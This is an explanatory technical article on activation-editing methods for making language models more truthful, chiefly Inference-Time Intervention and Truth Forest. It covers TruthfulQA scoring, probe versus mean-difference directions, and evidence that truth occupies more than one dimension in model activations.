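# Truthfulness activation editing with several directions, nonlinear probes and learned latent spaces

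## How shifting attention heads along one direction works

Activation editing methods change how a language model behaves without changing its weights. While the model generates text, added code alters some of its activations, the vectors that each layer computes and passes on, and this makes different words more likely. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, ITI, which edits activations to make answers more truthful. Each time the model produces a token (a word or a piece of one), ITI adds a fixed vector to the output of each of a few dozen attention heads. Several later methods follow the same procedure but change a step or two.

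On LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, a simple classifier on the model's activations told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself wrote a true answer. This gap was the starting point for Li and colleagues, who took it as a sign that the model in some sense has the right answer internally but fails to produce it. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, since choosing between two labels is easier than writing a correct sentence, and random guessing gets half the labels right. But if the information is there at all, intervening on it seems worth trying.

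### Attention heads, activations and probes

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one long vector for each token of the text. Every layer adds to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Each head combines information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on their content, and outputs a short vector for the current token. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for 1,024 in total, and each head's output vector has 128 numbers.

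In symbols, attention changes the residual stream $x_l$ at layer $l$ like this:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

$P_l^h$ projects the stream down to the head's 128 dimensions, $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ mixes information across tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back to full width. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, which the formula leaves out. ITI works on $x_l^h$, the 128-dimensional output of $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ before $Q_l^h$ is applied.

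A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors, here to tell true answers from false ones. ITI uses linear probes of the form $p(x_l^h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle\theta, x_l^h\rangle)$, which convert a weighted sum of the 128 numbers into a probability. The weights $\theta$ form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they also define a direction, and moving an activation along $\theta$ raises the probe's estimated probability that the answer is true. A good probe shows that the information is present in the head, but not that the model uses it when generating text.

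### TruthfulQA and its scores

ITI takes both its training data and its main test from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, threw out the questions it consistently got right and kept 437, then wrote 380 more without that filter. The best model of the time gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and a human participant to 94%. Larger models did worse than smaller ones because they were better at imitating web text, including its misconceptions.

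That last pattern no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the top scorers are now often the most generally capable models.

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" is therefore truthful, and a model that gave that answer to all 817 questions would score 100%. For this reason they also score informativeness, and the main metric for generated answers, True\*Info, combines the two. Lin and colleagues multiply the two scores for each answer and then average the results. GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers was truthful 58.1% of the time and informative 63.3% of the time. Multiplying those totals gives 37%, but only 21.4% of the answers were both, because the truthful answers were disproportionately uninformative. Li and colleagues describe their metric as a product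 of truthful and informative scores, which could mean either calculation.

Human marking is expensive, so most papers use GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to label answers to these questions as true or false. Lin and colleagues give its size as 6.7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues as 13 billion. A similar model labels informativeness. GPT-judge agreed with human labels 90–96% of the time on answers from model families outside its training data. It did worse on long answers and often mislabelled qualified or indirect ones, which is a slight drawback when testing a method that makes models hedge. Li and colleagues ran a blind human check on LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI and found that the automatic labels slightly overstated truthfulness and understated informativeness, without favouring either version.

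The multiple-choice scores are computed from the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer, without having it write an answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2, the score that Lin and colleagues originally defined, is the share of total probability that goes to true answers. The *TruthfulQA* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, lists both formats. The accuracy that Li and colleagues report is MC1.

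TruthfulQA's true and false reference answers can often be told apart without the question, which is a problem for ITI. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a two-option version and found little sign that models had exploited the flaw. That finding doesn't cover probes, which train on the answers and will use whatever separates the true ones from the false. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the dataset, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. An ITI probe could therefore get part of its accuracy from detecting an opening negation.

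Two further metrics, both computed on ordinary web text, measure the edit's side effects, and lower is better for both. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss of a language model, measures how improbable the actual next token is under the model, on average. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the edit moves the model's next-token predictions from the original ones, and it is zero when nothing changes.

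### The procedure

Li and colleagues join each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which average 3.2 true and 4.1 false per question. This gives 5,918 labelled pairs. They run every pair through the model and record the output of every attention head at the last token, where attention can draw on the whole answer. Then they train one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and test it on the remaining fifth. Many heads do no better than chance, but the best, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reaches 83.3% accuracy.

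The method ranks all heads by this validation accuracy and edits only the top $K$, usually 48, which is under 5% of the total. It leaves the other heads alone partly out of caution and partly because this works better. On LLaMA-7B, editing every head gave a True\*Info of 35.4 at its best strength, against 42.3 for the selected heads. Choosing individual coordinates by the size of their weights in one big probe gave 39.2, with a KL of 1.95, about seven times that of head selection.

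Each selected head then needs a truthful direction $\theta_l^h$, scaled to length one. This can be the probe's weight vector or the mean-difference direction, which Li and colleagues call mass mean shift. The mean-difference direction is the average activation on true answers minus the average activation on false answers.

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

No training is involved. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same closed form, and points out that with paired texts the subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common. TruthfulQA is nearly paired, since every question comes with both true and false answers, so the subtraction removes most of the topic but keeps any difference in style between the true and false answers.

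Next comes the size of the step. Activations vary more in some heads than in others, so Li and colleagues measure the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ of each head's activations along its direction and express the shift in those units. The strength $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations. In each selected head, the edit replaces the short vector $x_l^h$ before $Q_l^h$ maps it back to full width:

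$$x_l^h \;\longrightarrow\; x_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

Heads outside the top $K$ keep their normal output. The program repeats this for each new token until the answer is complete.

Values of $\alpha$ around 15 or 20 work well. These shifts seem large, but pushing the same number of heads 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changes LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that no single head has much effect on fluency or knowledge, while a coordinated push on many heads can shift a general disposition.

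### Why the edit is a constant

$Q_l^h$ is a linear map, so it can act on the head's normal output and on the shift separately, and the layer adds up the results. If $S_l$ is the set of selected heads in layer $l$, the shifts together contribute

$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} \sigma_l^h\, Q_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the question or on what the model has written so far. However many heads ITI edits in a layer, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream there, so one can write that vector into the model's bias terms once and generate text without further edits. Li did so for a LLaMA-2 chat model and released it as *honest_llama2_chat_7B*. Another release, *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B*, keeps the edit in a separate file of about 0.14 MB and applies it during generation. Generation then takes about 1.8 times as long as normal, presumably because of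 the software that intercepts the activations, since the additions take very little computation.

Using a bias term differs slightly from the procedure as described, because the bias acts at every token position, including those of the prompt, while the procedure edits only the position that predicts the next token. The two match exactly only if the runtime version edits the prompt too.

Because ITI gives the model the same push whether it was about to answer correctly or not, it can also make a true answer false. In the many before-and-after answers that Li and colleagues print, most changes are from false to true. For example, the unedited model said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while the edited one said it leaves broken pieces. Among 22 questions on superstitions, eight false answers became true and no true answers became false. But when asked whether there is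 a country where everyone loves anime, the unedited model correctly said no and the edited one named Japan.

### What the edit achieved on TruthfulQA

For their main results, Li and colleagues use two-fold cross-validation. They split the questions in half, use one half to train probes, rank heads and compute directions, and test on the other half. Then they swap the halves and pool the answers, so they never test a direction on a question they used to find it. The separation is not quite complete, because they chose $K$ and $\alpha$ using 81 of the same 817 questions. Both halves also come from one benchmark, with one style of question and answer. Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of it, and they suspected that if a model were given examples from it, the model's score would overstate its truthfulness elsewhere. Li and colleagues also tried the same vectors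 on three other benchmarks and found small gains.

The comparison of directions on LLaMA-7B used this protocol, with $\alpha$ tuned separately for each direction. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method, finds a direction from pairs of opposed answers without truth labels.

| Direction | $\alpha$ | True\*Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
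| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

Shifting along the mean difference raises True\*Info by nearly 12 points, compared with about four for the probe's weights. It also disturbs the model more, as the KL column shows. Its True\*Info had a standard deviation of about five points over five runs, if the reported figures are fractions, as their size suggests. Its lead of seven and a half points over the probe direction is probably real, but a lead of two or three points over ITI on a single run is very weak evidence that a later method is better.

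True\*Info rises by 12 points while MC1 rises by three, so the edit changes what the model writes much more than it changes which reference answer the model assigns the highest probability. Much of the gain may come from the model answering more carefully, and less from a change in what it treats as true.

The probe direction classifies activations better than the mean difference but makes a worse edit. Li and colleagues explain this with two elongated clouds of points. The line that best separates the clouds need not be perpendicular to the line joining their centres, because a classifier gives less weight to noisy coordinates and relies more on low-variance ones. If the clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best separating direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$, where the inverse matrix applies this weighting. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language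 Models* (2026) draws the same contrast between the mean difference, which depends only on the two centres, and a logistic-regression probe, which uses every training point to optimise the separation. Optimising the separation helps to classify activations but can be a handicap when shifting them, since the probe may put its weight on low-variance coordinates that the model hardly uses.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for probes that predict a number by linear regression. Along each principal direction $v$ of the activations, the probe's weight is

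$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ the variance along $v$, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get an enormous weight from a trace of chance correlation. With a very large penalty the weights become proportional to the covariance alone. For a true/false label that covariance is just the mean difference times a constant, so ITI's preferred direction is what a regression probe turns into under extreme regularisation.

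They tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth, by transplanting the part of one person's activation that lies along the probe's direction into another's and checking whether the predicted decade changed to match. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error, but transplanting along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction optimised for its effect. The explanation fits ITI's table, but this experiment doesn't test it directly, because it used birth years in the residual stream rather than truthfulness in single heads. A moderate penalty also did better than an extreme one, which leaves open whether the plain mean difference is the best direction available.

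### Strength, and the price of caution

As $\alpha$ grows, True\*Info first rises and then falls. Truthfulness alone keeps improving for longer, but a growing share of the answers are "I have no comment", which score zero for informativeness. The standard TruthfulQA prompt includes this phrase as the reply to give unless completely certain, and uses it to answer an example question about the square root of banana. The edit therefore amplifies an option that the prompt already offers. Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$ after a sweep over five random seeds, and they advise users to set the strength by trial and error, according to how concerned they are about false answers.

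Instruction-tuned models gained more than plain LLaMA-7B. The True\*Info score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, rose from 32.5 to 65.1. Vicuna, a similar model, rose from 51.5 to 74.0, with 88.6% of its answers true. Its KL was 1.41, about five times the disturbance caused by the best edit to plain LLaMA-7B.

Prompting outperformed ITI when Li and colleagues allowed each method only 5% of the questions. LLaMA-7B scored 43.5 with ITI, 49.5 with the examples in the prompt, and 51.4 with both. ITI's advantages are that it takes up no room in the prompt and, by their account, needs as few as 40 samples.

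### The second probe

The search for better versions began with a finding that Li and colleagues made while plotting the activations of their best head in two dimensions. They used the first probe's direction as one axis. For the other, they trained a second probe on the same data and forced its weights $\theta'$ to be orthogonal to the first probe's, a technique they took from Roger (2023), *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. The true and false answers overlap heavily in the plot, but the second probe still classified them better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single line. They don't report the second probe's accuracy or say whether chance means 50%, from random guessing, or about 56%, from always guessing "false", since false answers outnumber true ones. ITI itself never uses the second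 direction.

This shows less than it seems to. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that whenever two classes have different average activations, some linear classifier beats a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy. The first probe's weights do not point along the mean difference, which is why the two directions behave so differently in the table. Removing the first probe's direction therefore leaves part of the mean difference behind, and a second probe will pick it up almost automatically.

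If the first direction had been the mean difference, true and false answers would have the same average along every direction orthogonal to it. Because cross-entropy is convex, no linear probe restricted to those directions could then achieve a lower cross-entropy on that data than a constant guess. The second probe's success is therefore compatible with one underlying vector that the first probe only partly captured. It still shows that the first probe's direction misses some usable information, and Roger had already noted that many different linear probes reach high accuracy.

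An extra direction may not be worth shifting along even if it predicts the model's behaviour better than chance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions that predict when a model will give way and flip its answer. Removing a direction with a score of 0.632, comfortably above chance, changed nothing, and neither did removing one with a score of 0.710. Removing one with a score of 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish the score above which removing a direction has an effect. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses the model's behaviour in the search for directions. It defines a cone of truth directions, all the combinations of several orthogonal vectors with non-negative weights, and finds them by gradient descent, using the model's own yes-or-no answers as targets.

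ITI leaves a would-be improver five places to intervene:

- **Token positions.** ITI computes its directions from the last token of a finished answer, then applies them at every token of an unfinished one.
- **Number of directions.** Each selected head gets one, though the second probe suggests that one probe does not capture everything.
- **Choice of heads.** The ranking depends on a linear probe, which will miss a head that separates true from false along a curve.
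- **Editing space.** The shift happens in the head's own 128 dimensions, where truth may be mixed up with topic and style.
- **Strength.** A single $\alpha$ serves every question, including those the model would have answered correctly anyway.

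## Using several orthogonal directions in each head

*Truth Forest* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes ITI in two ways. It trains several probes in each head instead of one, and it reads activations from the middle of answers as well as the end. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the new reading positions, although the abstract presents the several probes first.

### How Truth Forest builds its edit

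For each head, Chen and colleagues first train an ordinary linear probe $\theta_1$, as in ITI. They then train another probe on the same activations and labels, with a penalty for pointing the same way as $\theta_1$, and go on like this, penalising each new probe for overlap with all the earlier ones. The loss for probe $k$ has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}(\theta_k) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}(\theta_k;\,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{k-1})$$

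$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}}$ grows as $\theta_k$ lines up with earlier probes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this overlap penalty. The constraint is soft, so a new probe may overlap an old one if this improves its classification enough. Li and colleagues had required exact orthogonality for the extra probe in their plot. As Chen and colleagues tightened the constraint, fewer probes classified well, as one would expect if $\theta_1$ already captures most of the usable signal.

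The method then adds the probes together with weights that shrink by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, from each probe to the next, and rescales the sum to length one. With $m$ probes:

$$\theta^{*} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{-k}\,\theta_k}{\left\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{-k}\,\theta_k \right\rVert}$$

The method then edits activations as ITI does, using $\theta^{*}$ as the truthful direction. The main experiments use three probes per head, 48 heads and a strength of 10.

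Chen and colleagues compare this with older methods that compute a gradient at every step of generation. For a linear probe, the gradient of the log probability of "true" is $(1-p)\,\theta$, where $p$ is the probe's current estimate. An edit that followed the gradient would therefore change activations a lot when the probe rates them as false and hardly at all when it already rates them as true. Truth Forest instead applies the same vector at every position, which adds very little computation.

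The other change, Random Peek, cuts each training answer at a uniformly random position and trains the probes on the heads' activations there, whereas ITI uses only the last token of the complete answer. Each fragment keeps the label of the whole answer. For the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a probe might train on the activation at "mirror" or at "seven", labelled false in both cases.

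Cutting answers short makes the labels noisier, because a true and a false answer often begin with the same words and a fragment that ends before they diverge could come from either. But it also trains the probes on the kind of position where the edit will act. Early positions might also help because true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation about four times as often as false ones, and early cuts put more weight on how an answer opens. A direction learned this way could partly be a push toward starting with "No", which would be useful on a benchmark full of misconceptions but less useful elsewhere. Chen and colleagues don't test for this.

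### Twenty-one degrees

How far does $\theta^{*}$ differ from the single probe direction $\theta_1$? If the three probes are unit vectors at exact right angles, the answer follows from Pythagoras. Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.368 : 0.135, so

$$\cos\angle(\theta^{*},\theta_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^{-2}+e^{-4}}} \approx 0.93$$

This is an angle of about 21 degrees. Two probes would give 20 degrees, and infinitely many would give less than 22, because the weights fall so fast. If the soft penalty lets later probes lean toward the first one, the real angle is smaller.

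The calculation relies on the method's description for the rescaling of $\theta^{*}$ to length one. According to the project's repository, Chen and colleagues were still preparing their code when AAAI accepted the paper. Without the rescaling, $\theta^{*}$ would point the same way, and going from one probe to three would lengthen the edit by only about 7%.

Truth Forest still adds one constant vector to each selected head, and this vector can be written into the model's bias terms, as with ITI. ITI could already use any direction in the head's 128-dimensional output space, including $\theta^{*}$, so training more probes can at best help find a better single vector.

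An extra probe at right angles to the first might find a useful direction because optimising the first for classification can turn it away from the mean difference between true and false answers. Suppose that true and false answers differ equally along two coordinates, but that activations are twice as spread out along the vertical one as along the horizontal. The mean difference then lies at 45 degrees to the horizontal, but the first probe's direction lies at only 14 degrees because the probe gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. The direction at right angles to it contains the rest of the mean difference. Adding this second direction with a relative weight of 0.368 turns the sum to 34 degrees, which corrects most of the distortion.

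If real heads behave this way, Truth Forest's sum should do somewhat better than one probe and somewhat worse than the plain mean difference, which needs no probes.

### Which change produced the gain

The results follow that order. The table shows True\*Info scores on LLaMA-7B from Chen and colleagues' experiments, averaged over four runs with two-fold cross-validation. The unedited model scores 29.6.

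| Direction | Read at last token | Read with Random Peek |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 34.1 | 49.7 |
| Three orthogonal probes | 36.7 | 50.2 |
| Mean difference | 42.1 | 63.2 |

These numbers come from two separate comparisons in the paper, and the strength varies. It is 15 for the 63.2 and for both ITI results in the last-token column, but 10 for the 50.2. The 49.7 comes from an ablation that adds only Random Peek to the unmodified model, presumably with one probe per head.

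In that ablation, orthogonal directions alone raise the score from 29.6 to 36.7, Random Peek alone raises it to 49.7, and the two together raise it to 50.2. The extra directions therefore add half a point when Random Peek is already in use. The full method's standard deviation is about 1.4 points. If the runs without extra directions vary as much, the difference between two four-run averages has a standard error of about one point, so the half-point gain could be noise. Multiple-choice accuracy is also nearly the same, at 28.7 without the extra directions and 28.8 with them.

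The apparent seven-point gain from orthogonal directions alone is measured against an unedited model, and most of it can be achieved with a single direction. ITI with one probe direction already scores 34.1, which leaves 2.6 points for the additional probes, close to the 2.3-point standard deviation of ITI's score. The additional probes may have a small real effect, and the geometry above gives a reason to expect one, but it is much smaller than the paper's main reported improvement.

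The introduction's figure of 63.2 for LLaMA-7B comes from a variant called Single Mass, not from orthogonal probes. Single Mass combines Random Peek with one mean-difference direction per head. This is the type of direction that worked best in ITI, but computed from fragments of answers instead of complete ones. Single Mass scores 13 points higher than the three-probe version, but it edits the model much more heavily, with a KL of 0.36 against 0.05. Some of the gain probably comes from the stronger edit, and it comes with a loss of informativeness. Dividing True\*Info by the truthfulness score gives about 82% informative answers for Single Mass and 91% for the three probes.

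This objection applies much less to Random Peek. ITI with a probe direction and Truth Forest with three probes have nearly the same KL (0.06 and 0.05), but their scores differ by 16 points. With the mean difference, the KL rises from 0.28 to 0.36 and the score rises by 21 points. On this evidence, an ITI user who wanted only one improvement from Truth Forest would do better to adopt the reading position than the extra probes.

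Random Peek changes which heads the method edits as well as the directions. When heads are ranked by the first probe's accuracy, only 19 of the top 48 are the same whether the probe reads the last token or a random position. The overlap is 13 heads for the second probe and 11 for the third. Random selection from 1,024 heads would give an overlap of two or three, so the rankings are clearly related, but most of the heads differ. Nobody has separated the effects of these two changes by running Random Peek's directions in the last-token heads.

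### The headline result and other models

According to its abstract, Truth Forest raised the truthfulness of Llama-2-7B from 40.8% to 74.5%. Those figures don't measure whether the answers were informative. True\*Info rose from 37.5 to 56.0, which is still a large gain but only slightly more than half the gain in truthfulness. The share of informative answers fell from about 92% to 75%.

Chen and colleagues also illustrate the metric by multiplying the total scores for truthfulness and informativeness, whereas Lin and colleagues multiplied the two scores for each answer. The two methods can give different results for a model that has become cautious. If every uninformative answer from the edited Llama-2-7B was a truthful "I have no comment", then about 50% of its answers were both true and informative, but multiplying the totals gives 56%.

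Truth Forest also improves the instruction-tuned models, raising Alpaca from 40.7 to 70.5, Vicuna from 55.4 to 78.8 and Llama 2-Chat from 58.6 to 76.7. The table doesn't include ITI results for these models, but Li and colleagues reported gains of 32.6 points for Alpaca and 22.5 for Vicuna, compared with 29.8 and 23.4 for Truth Forest. This comparison is rough because the starting scores differ between the two papers, but it doesn't suggest that Truth Forest has a large advantage on these models. Truth Forest did change Vicuna less, with a KL of 0.54 against ITI's 1.41.

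With only 5% of the questions as training data, Truth Forest scored 41.5 on LLaMA-7B and ITI scored 40.2. Putting those questions in the prompt as examples scored higher than either, at 45.9. Combining prompting with Truth Forest scored highest, at 57.5, compared with 48.2 for prompting with ITI. This is probably the strongest practical argument for Truth Forest, since anyone with a few dozen labelled questions can do both. However, these scores are for the whole method, and the ablation used the full data, so how much the extra probes contribute in this setting is unknown.

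Some of the Llama 2-Chat answers printed in the paper show what kinds of changes can raise a truthfulness score. In the advertising category, the edit turned two of 13 answers from false to true and none from true to false. Asked how long diamonds last, the unedited model answered that diamonds are forever, which counted as false. The edited model answered that diamonds are forever and therefore have no specific lifespan, which counted as true. Asked for the greatest show on Earth, the unedited model answered "the Olympics", which counted as false, and the edited model answered "I have no comment", which counted as true. The unedited model also correctly explained that "the ultimate driving machine" is a BMW phrase, while the edited model had no comment, but this did not change the truthfulness score because both answers counted as true.

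### More directions, larger disturbance

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of directions from one to six, skipping five.

| Directions | True\*Info (%) | True (%) | MC1 (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.2 | 43.1 | 20.7 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 38.4 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.7 | 23.2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 51.2 | 23.7 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 24.2 | 0.44 |

Three directions scored highest, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate number works best. However, True\*Info varies by less than four points, while the KL almost quadruples. An edit with one direction and a higher strength would also have a larger KL, and perhaps more true answers, so we can't tell from the table whether the additional directions helped or the model was simply edited more strongly. The sweep also involved different sets of heads and different strengths, so the rows may differ in more than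 the number of directions.

The settings can't have been good, because every row has lower multiple-choice accuracy than the unedited model (25.6) and lower True\*Info than the main result (50.2, at a KL of only 0.05).

The weighted sum makes the pattern harder to explain. If the directions are exactly orthogonal unit vectors, going from three to six turns $\theta^{*}$ by about three degrees. That seems too small to explain the 3.5-point drop in True\*Info and the increase of a quarter in the KL. Either much of this is noise, or something other than the direction also changed.

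A fair sweep would adjust the strength for each direction until all of them had the same KL. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, do this, although they vary the kind of direction and not the number. They define a continuous family

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class and $I$ the identity matrix. Here $\lambda$ is a regularisation setting and has nothing to do with Truth Forest's penalty. As with Emneby and colleagues' penalty, raising $\lambda$ gradually turns a probe-like direction into the plain mean difference. For each direction they measured how well it separated true from false TruthfulQA answers, and how much it changed the model's behaviour at a fixed KL on neutral sentences.

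Sadeghi and Becker tested three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In all three, the best direction for editing was different from the best for classifying, and was always closer to the mean difference. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations when they tested ten depths in each model, for both truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. This extends to truthfulness what Emneby and colleagues found for birth years. Sadeghi and Becker edit the residual stream rather than single heads, but their result makes it less likely that Single Mass outperforms the orthogonal probes only because of its larger KL.

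### The evidence for more than one dimension

Truthfulness may occupy more than one direction. Chen and colleagues trained five orthogonal probes on the fourth head of the 22nd layer and compared the true answers that each correctly identified. The more nearly orthogonal the probes were, the less these sets of answers overlapped, and plots of the activations showed clusters of answers that only one probe had identified. Using more probes also brought faster gains when training data was scarce.

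The low overlap is weaker evidence for several kinds of truth than it seems. If two probes each catch 60% of the true answers and their errors are independent, they will both catch only 43% of the answers that at least one of them catches. That could happen even if both were noisy measurements of the same thing. Averaging noisy measurements also makes good use of a small dataset, so the faster gains with little data don't require several kinds of truth either.

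Experiments that interfere with the signal to find its source give better evidence. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 12 models and four question-answering datasets to train probes to detect false answers that the models had written themselves. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, so that nothing from those words could reach later tokens, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and hardly changed for the others, which they call answer-anchored.

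Sorting examples by whether the probe's verdict flips will always produce two groups, and some answers may land in the group that doesn't flip only because the probe was very confident about them. Luo and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they replaced the key words of the question with those of another question, which should make a correct answer look wrong. The probe's verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In the second, they ran the answer through the model without the question, and the verdicts on answer-anchored examples stayed about the same.

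Question-anchored answers are more often correct than answer-anchored ones, and they tend to concern well-known people and things rather than obscure facts. A plausible interpretation is that the activations reflect a comparison between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and otherwise reflect only whether the answer resembles claims that tend to be true. TruthfulQA is poorly suited to learning the difference, because a simple decision tree can pick out many of its true answers without seeing the question.

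Another line of work finds two dimensions by looking at grammar. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, examined short factual statements and their negations, such as whether a Spanish word does or does not mean "enemy". A probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones, and they explain this by modelling the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

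Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. Among affirmative statements, the true ones also lie further along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ than the false ones, but negation reverses this order. A least-squares fit gives both directions.

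Bürger and colleagues score each direction by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. A useless direction scores 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ reaches 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together, while $t_P$ scores close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found similar subspaces in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models. The general direction, $t_G$, also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data.

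*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. An axis fitted on affirmative statements scores 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, nearly all of which it gets backwards.

Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when the material is varied or unfamiliar. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the axis (the main direction of the differences between paired true and false statements) scores 0.938 and a linear probe scores 0.989. On a mixture of TruthfulQA and another dataset of facts, they score 0.638 and 0.841. The wider gap shows that the axis is a poor choice for mixed material, but not that a good reading needs several dimensions, because a linear probe also reduces each activation to its position along one direction. Adding a second dimension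 to the axis did not improve the score on the well-known facts and raised it by 0.003 on the unfamiliar ones.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If they were exact opposites, they would lie on a single line and have an effective rank of one. With the probe that generalised better, the effective rank was 1.93 out of a possible two. So pushing an answer away from "false" does not necessarily push it toward "true", and might instead produce an answer that makes no claim.

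Truth directions also vary with the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that they emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that even a simple instruction to evaluate correctness changes them considerably.

### Why an edit gains less than a detector

The case for a subspace is therefore quite good, at least for detection. A detector can use several dimensions because it can combine its readings differently for different inputs. Luo and colleagues built one like this. It has one probe for question-anchored answers, another for answer-anchored ones, and a gate that estimates from the activation which kind it is dealing with:

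$$p = \pi\,p_Q + (1-\pi)\,p_A$$

On Llama-3-8B and the Natural Questions dataset, the method raised the AUC from 0.702 to 0.746. Combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.712, and a gate that chose at random gave 0.666, worse than a single probe. So the benefit came from matching the probe to the answer. Luo and colleagues use the method only to detect errors and don't try to change what the model writes.

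A constant edit adds the same vector whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In the formula from Bürger and colleagues, turning a false statement into a true one means moving its activation by $2(t_G + t_P)$ if the statement is affirmative and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ if it is negated, so no single vector does both. An edit along $t_G$ makes only part of the required move in each case, and adding any amount of $t_P$ helps one kind of statement at the expense of the other. Vicidomini measured a cosine of $-0.415$ between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, so a push of ten units along the affirmative direction moves a negated statement about four units toward false.

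Knowing about $t_P$ can still help to keep it out of the edit, and this doesn't take an extra probe. If a share $q$ of the training statements are affirmative, and truth is unrelated to polarity, the mean difference in this model works out as

$$\mu^{+}-\mu^{-} = 2\,t_G + 2(2q-1)\,t_P$$

$t_P$ cancels when there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. It won't cancel in TruthfulQA, because most of the answers don't open with a negation and those that do are more often true. If these longer answers behave like the simple statements in the experiment, which is far from certain, balancing the training data would fix the problem more directly than adding orthogonal probes.

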